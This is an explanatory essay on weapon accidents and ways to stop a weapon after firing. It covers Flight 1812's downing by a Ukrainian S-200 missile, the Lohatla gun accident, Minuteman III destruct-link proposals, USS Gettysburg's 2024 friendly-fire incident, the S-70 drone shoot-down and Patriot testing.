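Here σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar, R₁ is the distance from the ground radar to the object, and R₂ is the distance from the object to the missile. Suppose an airliner 250 kilometres away reflects 100 times as strongly as a small drone. Before launch the missile is close to the radar, so R₁ and R₂ are about equal and the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The airliner then gives the stronger echo if the drone is more than about 79 kilometres away. As the missile closes on the drone, R₂ shrinks and the drone's echo becomes much stronger than the airliner's. If the missile flies past, the drone is behind the seeker, and the airliner may be the only object ahead returning an echo.

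Investigators and officials have given different accounts of why the missile hit the airliner instead of the drone. Flight International reported that Russian investigators initially concluded that the missile missed the drone and then homed in on the airliner. American officials at first believed that a missile from the newer S-300 system had already destroyed the drone, leaving the S-200 missile without a target. Sergei Boyko, who investigated the crash for Russian prosecutors, said that the drone and the airliner overlapped on the Ukrainian radar and that the missile switched to the larger object after launch.

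Boyko's account comes from *Интервью старшего следователя-криминалиста Южного следственного управления на транспорте Сергея Бойко*, a 2016 page from the Investigative Committee of Russia that reproduces newspaper interviews with him and with Sergei Balabanov, a retired Ukrainian security officer. Balabanov, who said he was in the command post during the firing, is the only source here for several important details. The page is partisan, and it also blames Ukraine for the loss of a Malaysian airliner over Donbas in 2014, when Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict.

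Balabanov said the military had planned to hit the drone at short range. If so, the drone's echo was probably strong at launch, which makes it more likely that the missile missed the drone, or that another missile destroyed the drone first, than that the seeker switched targets early. He also said the airliner was flying at about the drone's speed. A continuous-wave seeker can tell objects apart by speed, because motion shifts the frequency of the echo, but this would not have helped if the two aircraft were flying at similar speeds.

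### A closed area smaller than the missile's reach

The chairman of the Russian state commission said that the missile covered 154 miles (248 kilometres) in 220 seconds, according to BreakingNews.ie. Other estimates run up to 300 kilometres. Even by the commission's figure, the airliner was well outside the area that Balabanov said Ukraine had closed to traffic.

| Distance from the launcher | What it marks | According to |
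|---|---|---|
| 180 km | Edge of the closed area | Balabanov |
| 200–250 km | Range of the missile type | CSIS |
| 248 km | Point where the missile reached the airliner | Russian commission |
| 255 km | Range in the missile's papers | Balabanov |
| 270 km | Limit of the guidance radar | Felstead |
| Over 300 km | Distance such a missile can sometimes fly | Balabanov |

The planners seem to have based the size of the area on where they expected to hit the drone. But a missile that misses keeps flying, and a homing missile can also turn. Balabanov said the area should have had a radius of at least twice the missile's range, or more than 500 kilometres. A circle that size around Feodosia would include part of northern Turkey, so by his rule nobody could have safely fired an S-200 there. He said he had opposed the exercise for reasons like these.

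A less demanding rule would have protected Flight 1812. If the closed area was a sector of a circle, extending it from 180 to 255 kilometres would have doubled its size and put the airliner inside it. Ukraine would also have had to warn foreign controllers. Boyko said Ukraine sent its warnings only within the country, although an international airway crossed the missile's path.

Balabanov said that the missiles were also past their 20-year service life and that the military was firing them partly to justify extending it. Their age made their behaviour harder to predict, which was a reason for a larger margin. The Ukrainian military had also had a warning in April 2000, when a training rocket hit an apartment building, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Missile Downs Russian Jet*.

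### The order to self-destruct

The missile carried a self-destruct mechanism, which Air Power Australia's *S 200VE Vega* lists among its parts. According to Balabanov, the crew told the general directing the exercise that guidance had failed and that he should order the missile to self-destruct. The general did not give the order. Balabanov said the general began debating with the crew's commander about firing a second missile, then told an S-300 unit to shoot at the drone.

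Felstead, writing soon after the crash, suggested instead that the missile may not have responded to commands from the ground. Neither account has strong support, since Felstead was speculating and Balabanov was speaking fifteen years later. If Balabanov is right, the crew recognised the problem and had a remedy, unlike the controllers of the Chancellorsville drone.

At its average speed of about 1.1 kilometres per second, the missile would have left the closed area after 160 seconds and reached the airliner a minute later. That is a long time in a missile test, but too short for people to debate whether to destroy the missile. A timer set to 150 seconds would have destroyed it at roughly 170 kilometres without anyone having to decide, although planners would have to use the missile's real speed at each stage of flight, not the average.

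The operators could also have intervened by switching off the ground radar. The missile used semi-active homing, so without the radar's beam its seeker would have had no echo to follow and the missile should have lost guidance. It would still have come down, but probably not within 15 metres of an aircraft. None of the accounts mentions an attempt to switch off the radar.

### What investigators found and Ukraine disputed

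The investigation report's final statement, quoted by Aviation Safety Network, identifies the missile type, its warhead and a launch position near Feodosia. Felstead reports that investigators found small metal balls, like those in an S-200 warhead, in the victims' bodies and in pieces of the airframe. According to Air Power Australia, the warhead has 37,000 fragments. If they spread evenly in all directions, about 13 would pass through each square metre at 15 metres. A Russian coastal radar had also recorded an object that was not broadcasting its course or altitude.

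Ukraine at first denied any involvement. UNIAN's *Vladimir Tkachev* (2001) shows the head of the country's air defences on 8 October beside a diagram of the trajectories, rejecting any possibility of a hit. Ukrainian officials argued that the airliner had been too far away. Their argument had some basis, because the distance was close to the limit of the missile's rated range, but a missile may fly beyond the range within which it is meant to be effective.

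ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* reports that by 12 October the head of Ukraine's security council had conceded that an unintentional hit was possible. When the Russian commission formally blamed Ukraine, he said Kyiv was not disputing the commission's account but wanted more facts and calculations. The defence minister, Oleksandr Kuzmuk, admitted he had never doubted that an S-200 brought the airliner down.

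Ukraine later returned to its denial in court. It paid $15.6 million to the victims' relatives between 2003 and 2005, but it denied legal responsibility in its agreement with Israel. In a case brought by relatives, the defence ministry argued that a Ukrainian missile could not have hit the aircraft, and in 2007 a Kyiv appeals court found that the military was not liable. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv court refuses to reimburse S7 Airlines* describes a later ruling against the airline, which wanted $15.3 million for the aircraft. Kuzmuk's admission went against his own interest, so it deserves more weight than a ministry's defence against a claim for damages. The cause of the crash is fairly certain, but it is unclear why nobody destroyed the missile in flight.

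### The gun at Lohatla

At Lohatla, crews from an air-defence regiment were firing Oerlikon GDF Mk V guns, Swiss-designed weapons with two 35 mm barrels. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart and facing north, with ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition.

South Africa's defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The gun at the right-hand end of the row jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the row. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

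The layout of the guns made the swing much more dangerous. A row at right angles to the direction of fire keeps the crews out of each other's line of fire, but if a gun at the end turns 90 degrees towards the others, it points at all of them. A shell from this type of gun leaves the barrel at about 1,175 metres per second and reaches the neighbouring gun in less than a fiftieth of a second. Placing each gun further back than the last would have put fewer people in line with a single burst, although it would have created other dangerous angles.

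Early reports described a much larger burst. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) said that the gun fired hundreds of shells while spinning through 360 degrees, and that an officer could not shut it down because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. Lekota said it fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second, and *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) quotes him as saying one-eighth of a second. At the gun's usual 550 rounds a minute, one barrel fires about nine shells a second, so 15 to 20 shells would take around two seconds. Either way, nobody could have reacted in time to stop the burst.

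### A broken part or faulty software

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. It found that a connection broke between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but according to Lekota the manufacturer had not told South Africa or explained how to correct the fault.

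The pins also help explain why earlier firing gave no warning. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. If ten of 48 guns had sheared pins, a random set of eight would include at least one such gun about 87 per cent of the time. A gun could evidently work normally for hundreds of rounds while damage built up in a part the crew did not see.

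The software explanation came mainly from Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the air-defence artillery in the 1990s. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The team had put up steel poles with a rope between them to keep the gun from swinging, and the gun knocked them down. Young also said he had heard that Oerlikon warned against fully automatic control of the Mk V. Because South Africa was under an arms embargo, it automated the guns without the manufacturer.

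His account is a good reason to distrust the automation, but it does not fit this accident well. Lekota said the crews had set the guns to manual, a mode in which they aim the gun and clamp it in position. The computer's safety boundaries apply only in electric mode, when the barrels are free to move. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police investigation also found a mechanical fault. The broken connection and the ten damaged guns are direct evidence of such a fault, whereas no one has published a software error that would produce the swing. The published findings do not explain what force turned the gun so quickly.

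Young's other criticism still stands despite the official finding. He said that end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc, seemed not to have been in place. They would have halted the swing and cut the mounting's electrical and hydraulic power. The police and the board found no negligence, but Young considered the apparent absence of end-stops negligent. The soldiers' union blamed age and poor maintenance, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). Working end-stops would have kept the gun from turning toward the other crews even if it had a broken gearbox, bad software or poor maintenance.

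The board wanted the guns redesigned and put through a new operational test before the army accepted them again. In the meantime the army suspended live firing with them. The guns did return to use, since Army Technology reports a later order for spare parts.

### Stopping a shell before it leaves the barrel

Operators cannot stop a shell after firing it. A missile has room for a receiver and an explosive charge, and its operators may have a minute to use them, but the shells at Lohatla hit people almost as soon as they left the gun. Safety therefore depends on restricting where the gun can point, when it can fire and where people stand.

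A range gives each gun a firing arc, the span of directions in which it may shoot, and keeps the ground clear as far as the shells can fly. This area extends far beyond the targets because shells that miss keep going and may ricochet when they land. Software can enforce the arc, but it depends on the same sensors and motors that aim the gun. A steel end-stop works independently of them and should hold even when the gearbox breaks. That independence makes it comparable to a flight termination receiver with its own radio link and battery.

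The crew has to be near the gun to load and repair it, so a range cannot clear everyone away. It can keep other people behind the line and stop all firing while technicians work on a jammed gun. Restarting a repaired gun unloaded would be another simple precaution, because if the fault appears when the motors start, the gun would swing without shooting anyone.

### Position limits and target choice

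The missile left the closed area and the gun turned outside its proper arc, so a device that enforced those limits automatically would probably have prevented the deaths in both accidents. According to the official account, the gun was in manual mode and pointed the wrong way without having selected a target, so the gun accident is poor evidence about autonomous weapons.

Flight 1812 is closer to the problem posed by autonomous weapons. The missile probably began following the airliner while still inside the closed area, where its position was acceptable. If a range aircraft had been filming the test 30 kilometres beyond the drone, the missile could have destroyed it without coming near the boundary, and an officer watching a map would have seen a normal flight until the explosion. Misidentification can have the same result in war, as it did when American Patriot missiles shot down friendly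 aircraft in 2003.

Range staff can sometimes tell that a weapon is following the wrong object, because they know where the target drone is. They can compare the drone's direction from the missile with the direction the seeker is pointing, and end the flight if the two differ. The S-200 crew apparently had this kind of information when it reported that guidance had failed. The method works less well for a weapon that is supposed to choose among several objects, because staff would also have to know which choice was right.

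Ranges therefore try to ensure that a weapon does no harm if it picks the wrong target. One way is to use an inert warhead, as the Air Force did when its YFQ-44A drone fired an inert missile in July 2026. An inert warhead might well have saved Flight 1812, because a missile that passes 15 metres away without exploding normally does no damage. Instruments can record when the fuse would have fired, so the test loses little except evidence about the warhead. Inert shells would have helped less at Lohatla, because a solid shell can still kill anyone it hits.

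Keeping people out of the whole area a weapon can reach protects them even from a live warhead, but this quickly gets harder as the weapon's range increases. For a homing weapon, the cleared area has to include everything the weapon could turn towards, not just a corridor around the planned path. If that area would be too large, testers can shorten the weapon's range by loading less propellant or adding a timer.

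Ranges also require a person to consent before a weapon fires. A fault in the consent signal is far safer if it prevents firing than if it lets the weapon keep firing. Janes reports that Rheinmetall's Skyranger 35, a newer 35 mm gun turret, did not fire at a demonstration in Switzerland because a defective pin in its hand controller affected a redundant safety signal for the trigger.

Consent before firing did not prevent either accident. The S-200 crew had agreed to shoot at a drone and the gunners at Lohatla to shoot at ground targets, but both weapons then turned elsewhere. With a semi-active missile, people can in effect withdraw consent during the flight by switching off the radar. They cannot do this with a missile that carries its own transmitter and selects its own target, unless its designers add a link for that purpose.

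## Destroying one's own weapon after launch in war

The crew of the S-200 that destroyed Flight 1812 apparently had a way to blow up its missile in flight but was not given the order. Other weapons are deployed for war without such a device, even when the same model carries one in tests. The American Minuteman III, a nuclear missile based in underground silos, seems to be one of them.

### The Minuteman III on the range and on alert

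An unarmed Minuteman III left its silo at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California around midnight on 1 November 2023. A typical test carries the re-entry vehicle, the shell that would hold a nuclear warhead, about 6,800 kilometres to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, according to the Associated Press's *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* (2023). This flight ended early over the Pacific. Range personnel spotted an anomaly and sent the destruct command, according to Noozhawk's *Vandenberg officials mum on outcome of Minuteman ICBM test*.

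Vandenberg Space Force Base's *MINUTEMAN III TEST PROVIDES VITAL DATA BEFORE TERMINATION* puts the termination at 12:06 a.m. and defines an anomaly as any unexpected event during the test. The cause may lie in the missile or in the test equipment, so the range may have destroyed a working missile, as officials in New Zealand did with the first Electron rocket. The range lost one unarmed missile and the data from the rest of the test.

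In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, write that a country cannot recall or disable a nuclear missile, such as the Minuteman III, after firing it in war. They write that the United States chose this deliberately because hostile radio signals might otherwise disable the weapon.

According to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, missiles in flight tests usually had explosives on the airframe that the range could set off by radio. Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the Air Force's nuclear missiles, refused to put these explosives on operational missiles in case the Soviet Union found a way to detonate them all in flight. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, also feared that people with inside knowledge could use a recall or self-destruct mechanism to "dud" the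 weapon.

The evidence that the deployed Minuteman III has no destruct function is good but indirect. Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) stated that no American nuclear missile had one. Frankel had searched Air Force and contractors' archives and asked former officials, including two secretaries of defence, but could not find even an official study of the idea. Allen and Levin write that nothing has changed since. All three writers want the United States to add such a function, and none cites an Air Force document on the Minuteman III in its silos.

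### Frankel's plan for undoing a launch

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that, looking back on the Cold War, an unauthorised launch might have been about as likely as an authorised one, yet the government had spent almost nothing on reversing an unauthorised launch. American weapons had coded locks, called permissive action links, which keep anyone without the code from using them, but in 1990 the Navy's nuclear weapons at sea still lacked them. These locks also cannot stop a missile after launch.

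Frankel also had a legal argument. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the owner would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". He found it remarkable that neither the armed forces nor most arms-control specialists had paid attention to this sentence. The promise has little content if the owner has no means of disabling or destroying the weapon, though a government could answer that it had promised only to use whatever means it had at the time.

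Frankel called his system destructive action links. It had to detect every launch, report it to a control centre, let someone decide whether to destroy the missile, send a destruct signal and tell the other countries concerned. Radar, sensors at the silos and existing early-warning satellites could detect ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles are too cool for the satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, after a delay to conceal the launch site. Only people with the authority to order a launch could order a missile destroyed.

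The destruct equipment on a range works while the engines are burning. According to Allen and Levin, that is only the first five minutes of a half-hour flight from the United States to Russia. Frankel doubted that this would be long enough to notice a distant launch, establish whether anyone had authorised it and decide what to do. He therefore wanted to destroy the re-entry vehicles in mid-flight, high above the atmosphere, with a signal relayed by satellite.

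The radio link posed no great difficulty. Frankel assumed 50 different codes of 32 bits each, repeated six times within ten minutes with long gaps between messages, which required a data rate of 160 bits per second. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the earth, could transmit at that rate to a simple antenna on the re-entry vehicle with about 12 watts of power, including a large allowance for losses.

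The harder problem was convincing the country under the missile's path that it was no longer a threat. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheapest, but the other side would still see it coming on radar and might retaliate. A conventional explosion would be visible, but the other side might suspect a fake that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore considered a very small nuclear explosion near the top of the missile's arc, because satellites could detect its X-rays. A cruise missile could instead disarm itself, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb to where radar could see it and broadcast its change of course. A test range doesn't have this problem, because it only needs the vehicle to come down in the right place.

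### Keeping an enemy out of the link

Strategic Air Command objected that an enemy might use the destruct link against missiles that the President had meant to launch. Frankel's first safeguard was to make each code a random number, stored in advance in the missile and at the control centre. A codebreaker might use one encrypted order in words to help read the next, but could not use one random number to work out another.

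The missile would also accept only a few attempts. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion values, so an enemy with 100 tries would have one chance in 43 million of guessing it. Even if the enemy made 100 tries at each of 400 missiles, roughly the number of Minuteman IIIs now in silos, the chance of destroying even one would be about one in 100,000. The designers could make interference harder by changing the frequency, the length of the message and the times at which the receiver listens.

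A spy might steal the codes instead. Frankel proposed changing them regularly and encrypting each new one with a one-time pad, a random key held only at the two ends of the line. No single centre would hold all the codes. The designers could also split each code into parts so that any three of, for example, five centres could assemble it. If a spy has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting into each centre, the chance of getting into at least three is 0.9 per cent. If an attack has the same chance of destroying each centre, there is also a 0.9 per cent chance that too few will remain to assemble and send the code.

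For a president who wanted assurance that there was no risk at all, Frankel added a second code that permanently disables the destruct circuit. The circuit would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send the disable code, and after that even an enemy with every destruct code could not trigger the circuit.

This answer is ingenious but doesn't cover every case. The disable code has to get through when an attack may have damaged communications. Frankel would also withhold the code if leaders had launched on warning, meaning they had fired because sensors reported incoming missiles, since the report might be false. The link would then stay open for most of the flight, and the missiles would depend on the secrecy of the codes when an enemy has the strongest reason to break that secrecy.

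### Unreliable missiles and rash leaders

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea of a destruct link mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. He replied that they liked prelaunch locks even less. A lock can stop a commander from firing, whereas a destruct link leaves the commander free to fire but lets someone higher up destroy the weapon after launch. His point about the commander's authority is a good one, but it doesn't address reliability. A simple fault can set off a destruct charge, as happened on a V-2 in 1951.

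Random faults would probably be tolerable. If the device wrongly destroyed one missile in 1,000, a force of 400 would lose less than half a missile on average. Strategic Air Command feared that a single discovery would let an enemy destroy the whole force at once, a risk that this average does not capture. Frankel calculated that an enemy would be extremely unlikely to guess a code, but the calculations assume that the electronics contain no hidden flaw. Allen and Levin also assume that nobody has tampered with the microelectronics.

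Another objection is that leaders might launch more readily if they believed they could change their minds. Frankel acknowledged that a president might "play chicken" with missiles in the air. He answered that forty years of nuclear history hardly suggested this, and that the extra time would reduce the danger of a false alarm. Under a policy of launch on warning, leaders have a few minutes to decide whether an attack is real, and a destruct link would give them about 20 more.

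The reply is only partly convincing. The history he appealed to all comes from a time when leaders knew they could not call a missile back, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if they could. Frankel himself thought the link would make launch on warning more credible, so an enemy would expect a launch sooner. The enemy would also see the missiles on radar and might not wait 20 minutes to find out whether they would be destroyed. A destruct link therefore seems safer for a launch that nobody authorised than for one that leaders order provisionally.

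The Air Force focuses on preventing wrongful launches. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, its safety rules for nuclear software make it much easier to block a launch than to enable one. These rules address accidents and rogue officers, but not a properly authorised launch based on a false warning.

The proposal has come back from time to time. In a short item, Cole (2001) reports that former senator Sam Nunn suggested self-destruct devices as a cheaper and more effective protection than missile defence. Allen and Levin want an abort function on the Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III. They argue that officials still judge the risk by old electronics, although engineers now have much better ways to secure a radio channel and could load the codes just before launch.

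### How sure someone must be before destroying a weapon

The disagreement between the range and Strategic Air Command is easier to follow with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the weapon is dangerous to the wrong people, and H the harm it would then do if it flew on. V is the value of a sound weapon to its owner, and T is the harm that termination itself does, for example when wreckage falls on a house. Letting the weapon fly costs pH on average. Destroying it always costs T, and also wastes V if the weapon was sound, which has a probability of 1 − p. The owner should therefore terminate if

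pH > (1 − p)V + T

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of danger that justifies termination:

p > (V + T) / (H + V)

The units in the table are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Situation | H | V | T | Terminate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test over empty ground | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Combat, wreckage falls on empty ground | 100 | 50 | 0 | 33% |
| Combat, wreckage falls among people | 100 | 50 | 20 | 47% |
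| Nuclear missile, possibly launched by mistake | 10,000 | 50 | 20 | 0.7% |

A range safety officer can act on a faint suspicion because a test vehicle is worth little compared with the people it might hit. In the second combat case, the weapon could be protecting a ship and destroying it might injure somebody, so a commander needs a nearly 50 per cent probability that something is wrong. If the harm from termination (T) is as large as the harm from letting a faulty weapon continue (H), the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and termination only breaks even when a fault is certain.

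The result also depends on whose harm the commander counts. One who gives little weight to enemy civilians will arrive at a smaller H and destroy fewer doubtful weapons.

By this rule Frankel was right about a missile already in the air, because the harm from a mistaken nuclear strike is so great that even a small chance of a mistake justifies destroying the missile. Strategic Air Command was asking whether the equipment should be on board, which requires a different calculation. Suppose that one weapon in 1,000 is dangerous, that the equipment stops nine out of ten of these, and that H is 100. Ignoring T, the equipment then prevents 0.09 units of harm per launch. With V at 1, it is worth having even if it wrongly destroys up to 9 per cent of sound weapons. With V at 50, that limit falls to about 0.18 per cent.

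Engineers might well keep random faults from destroying more than one sound weapon in 550. In war, however, an enemy will also try to trigger the termination system, and nobody can measure in advance how often that will succeed.

### Why a lost link should not destroy the weapon

A fail-safe receiver that ends the flight when it loses the signal makes sense on a test range, which can keep other users off the frequency. In combat, an enemy with a strong enough transmitter could jam the signal and bring down every such weapon within the transmitter's reach, without cracking a code, hitting the weapons or even finding them on radar. The enemy would also have some choice over where they fell.

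Jamming also makes the loss of signal less informative. Suppose a drone has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and dangerous drones lose their link half the time. If only 1 per cent of sound drones lose their link on a range without jamming, a drone that has lost its link has a 34 per cent chance of being dangerous, far above the range's threshold of 1 per cent. If an enemy jams 40 per cent of the sound drones, that chance falls to 1.2 per cent, far below both combat thresholds in the table.

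Frankel's design avoids this problem because the missile destroys itself only when it receives the right code. A jammer could not trigger destruction, but it could keep a destruct order from arriving when the owner needs it.

Returning home is a milder response to a lost command link than self-destruction, because an enemy who cuts the link only delays the weapon instead of causing its destruction. This option is not available for a missile on a ballistic path, which cannot turn back.

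### Missiles that destroy themselves and drones that turn away

Some weapons do have a fallback in combat. An air-defence missile that misses may carry on over its owner's territory with a live warhead, and a timer or similar device can blow it up in the air. The decision rule explains why armed forces can accept this. After a miss, V is close to zero and an intact warhead hitting the ground is usually worse than scattered fragments, so even a modest chance of danger justifies destroying the missile. An enemy gains nothing by triggering the device at that point, because the missile has already failed.

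An automatic self-destruct device needs a clock or some other way to detect a miss, a power supply and a working fuse, but no radio link or human decision. It cannot help if the missile reaches something else before the device triggers, as the S-200 missile did with Flight 1812.

Some missiles can also receive information after launch that makes them destroy themselves. On 22 June 2017, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency fired an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor at a test target. According to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*, a sailor managing the data link mistakenly labelled the incoming target as friendly, which started the interceptor's self-destruct sequence. The agency's director said the interceptor and the ship's Aegis combat system were not the root cause, although the review was still under way.

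This safeguard is closer to what an autonomous weapon would need than a boundary on a map, because it destroyed the interceptor based on what it was about to hit. It required a working link between ship and missile and, above all, a correct label. Because the target was wrongly labeled as friendly, the safeguard destroyed the interceptor before it could hit the target it was meant to destroy.

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles until it or its operator has found a target. Canceling its attack is often a better fallback than destroying it. If the design allows it, the operator watches the target through the drone's camera during the dive and can wave the drone off, so that it pulls up and keeps circling. The owner keeps the weapon, so V is not lost, and nothing falls on the people below. It is therefore reasonable to wave off an attack on much weaker evidence than destroying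 the drone would require.

A wave-off needs live pictures, a command link, controls that respond and enough height. If a munition starts its dive at 300 metres, travels at 50 metres per second and needs the last 100 metres to pull up, the command has to take effect within four seconds. If the pictures and the command together take half a second to travel, the operator has 3.5 seconds to recognise that what looked like a lorry is an ambulance and react. Jamming can make a wave-off impossible, so designers have to decide beforehand whether a munition should continue or break off if the operator loses the pictures during the dive.

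### Two missiles from USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18 Super Hornet jets for anti-ship missiles and fired on both. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea during a fight with Houthi forces from Yemen. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea.

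The people involved got a warning almost at once. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, an officer on duty, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. Others called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored or did not hear them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

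The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. At one kilometre per second, a missile would cover 300 kilometres in five minutes, and the jets were closer than that, on their way to land on a nearby ship. An order given after five minutes could therefore have prevented further shots but could not have saved either jet, whatever equipment the missiles carried.

It is uncertain whether anyone stopped the second missile. Soon after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was examining whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance, which implies that the ship could have done so. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the missile deactivated before impact. But according to quotes from the investigation, the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out while their pilot used the afterburners to get away. Neither Marine Corps Times nor TWZ mentions a command from the ship,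 and the missile may have run out of energy.

The crew had little chance of recognising its mistake in time, because the equipment for telling friend from enemy was unreliable. A data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The electronic identification system also had a fault, which the sailors on watch did not know about because they had recently come on shift. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the investigation, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also attributes the mistake to a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning people speaking up firmly when they see an error. TWZ reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group.

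On a range, the test team knows which aircraft is the target, and the staff have agreed in advance who will call a halt. Gettysburg's crew had to work out both during an attack. The crew had also just seen a real threat, which makes holding fire seem more dangerous. If an officer believes an object on the screen is an anti-ship missile, V includes the ship and everyone aboard, and the rule strongly favors letting the interceptor fly.

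### The Russian drone that crossed the front

On 5 October 2024 Russia apparently used a fighter to destroy its own S-70 Okhotnik drone, as a flight termination system would on a test range. The Okhotnik is a stealthy combat drone that weighs more than 20 tonnes and has a wingspan of about 20 metres. It was flying over Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka, about 20 kilometres from the front. Videos show another aircraft shooting it down with a short-range missile.

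Neither government had officially explained the incident when the BBC published *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. Ukrainian officials at first claimed to have shot down a Russian warplane. The attacker was probably a Russian Su-57, the stealth fighter that the S-70 is designed to work with, although Jennings notes in *Ukraine conflict* that the video does not confirm this.

Most analysts think Russia had lost control of the drone. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) treats this as established, and the BBC's analysts mention Ukrainian jamming as a possible cause. Kyiv Post describes reported radio intercepts in which the Su-57's pilot tries and fails to regain radio control. British intelligence, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, concluded that Russia probably waited until the last moment to shoot the drone down, after every attempt to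 recover it had failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* discusses other explanations, including a staged loss to mislead Western analysts, but that seems far-fetched, and loss of control fits the evidence best.

If jamming cut the link, a fail-safe triggered by loss of signal would have let Ukraine destroy the drone easily. But without one, the drone continued into enemy airspace, and any return-home routine it had did not turn it round.

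The improvised fallback required a piloted fighter close by, armed with a missile that could lock on to an aircraft built to be hard to detect. No country could provide such an escort for every cheap drone. The pilot also had to know that the drone was beyond recovery, and somebody had to decide to shoot. Russia had to risk one of its roughly 30 Su-57s, a dozen of which were set up for testing, within reach of Ukrainian air defences. At an assumed 250 metres per second, the drone would have flown 20 kilometres past the front in 80 seconds, so the decision came late even though the aircraft were flying together.

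Russia's purpose also differed from that of a test range, since it presumably wanted to keep the drone's technology from Ukraine. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reports that photographs showed the remains on a house that had caught fire. Espreso's *Ukrainian forces down Russian aircraft in Kostiantynivka, Donetsk region* (2024) reports that the head of the town's military administration told reporters debris had damaged several houses but hurt nobody. In the decision rule, T was well above zero, but the harm fell on people whose losses Russia had little reason to count.

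The shot worked badly even as a way to keep the drone's secrets. One outer wing landed largely intact, the engine was mostly in one piece, and parts of a glide bomb survived. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia shoots down its own Okhotnik drone* relays a Forbes report that Russia then fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site to destroy what was left. Ukrainian investigators still recovered much of the wreckage.

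## Patriot missiles in 2003: a tested system in combat

Patriot, the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a hold-fire command that destroys its own missiles in flight, according to UPI (2003). Despite this command, Patriot missiles killed three airmen by mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By then the Army had been testing the system for about twenty years, and several exercises had pointed to this danger.

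A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and up to eight launchers. Engineers designed it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to hit ballistic missiles. In Iraq, crews were assigned only to intercept ballistic missiles, but they were also allowed to defend the battery against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

### What the tests had measured

In 1996 the Army tested a Patriot upgrade that included new software for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Software of this kind misidentified a British jet in 2003. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) describes how ordinary soldiers were to run three batteries and a battalion headquarters through three 72-hour exercises. The crews would use both semi-automatic mode, in which a person orders the launch, and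 automatic mode, in which the computer launches unless somebody stops it.

The plan called for live aircraft to make 188 passes as hostile aircraft and 28 as friendly ones. This mix suited the main question, whether the upgraded system could find and engage its targets, but 28 passes provide little evidence of how often it would misidentify friendly aircraft. Even if the batteries identified all 28 correctly, the error rate could still be as high as about one in ten, at 95 per cent confidence.

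The requirements limited erroneous engagements, but the planners left that limit to a later test with newer software. The limit covered decoys, false targets, artillery shells and friendly missiles, but did not mention friendly aircraft. A separate requirement set the percentage of aircraft that the system had to identify correctly as friend, foe or unknown. However, a system that misidentified every friendly aircraft in this test and correctly identified every hostile one would still have scored 87 per cent.

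Testers could not fire real ballistic or anti-radiation missiles at a crewed battery, so crews faced those threats in a simulator. The aircraft flew only by day for safety, and aviation rules limited the jamming. The programme ended with a live-fire test against two targets, a drone and an old Patriot missile used to simulate a ballistic missile.

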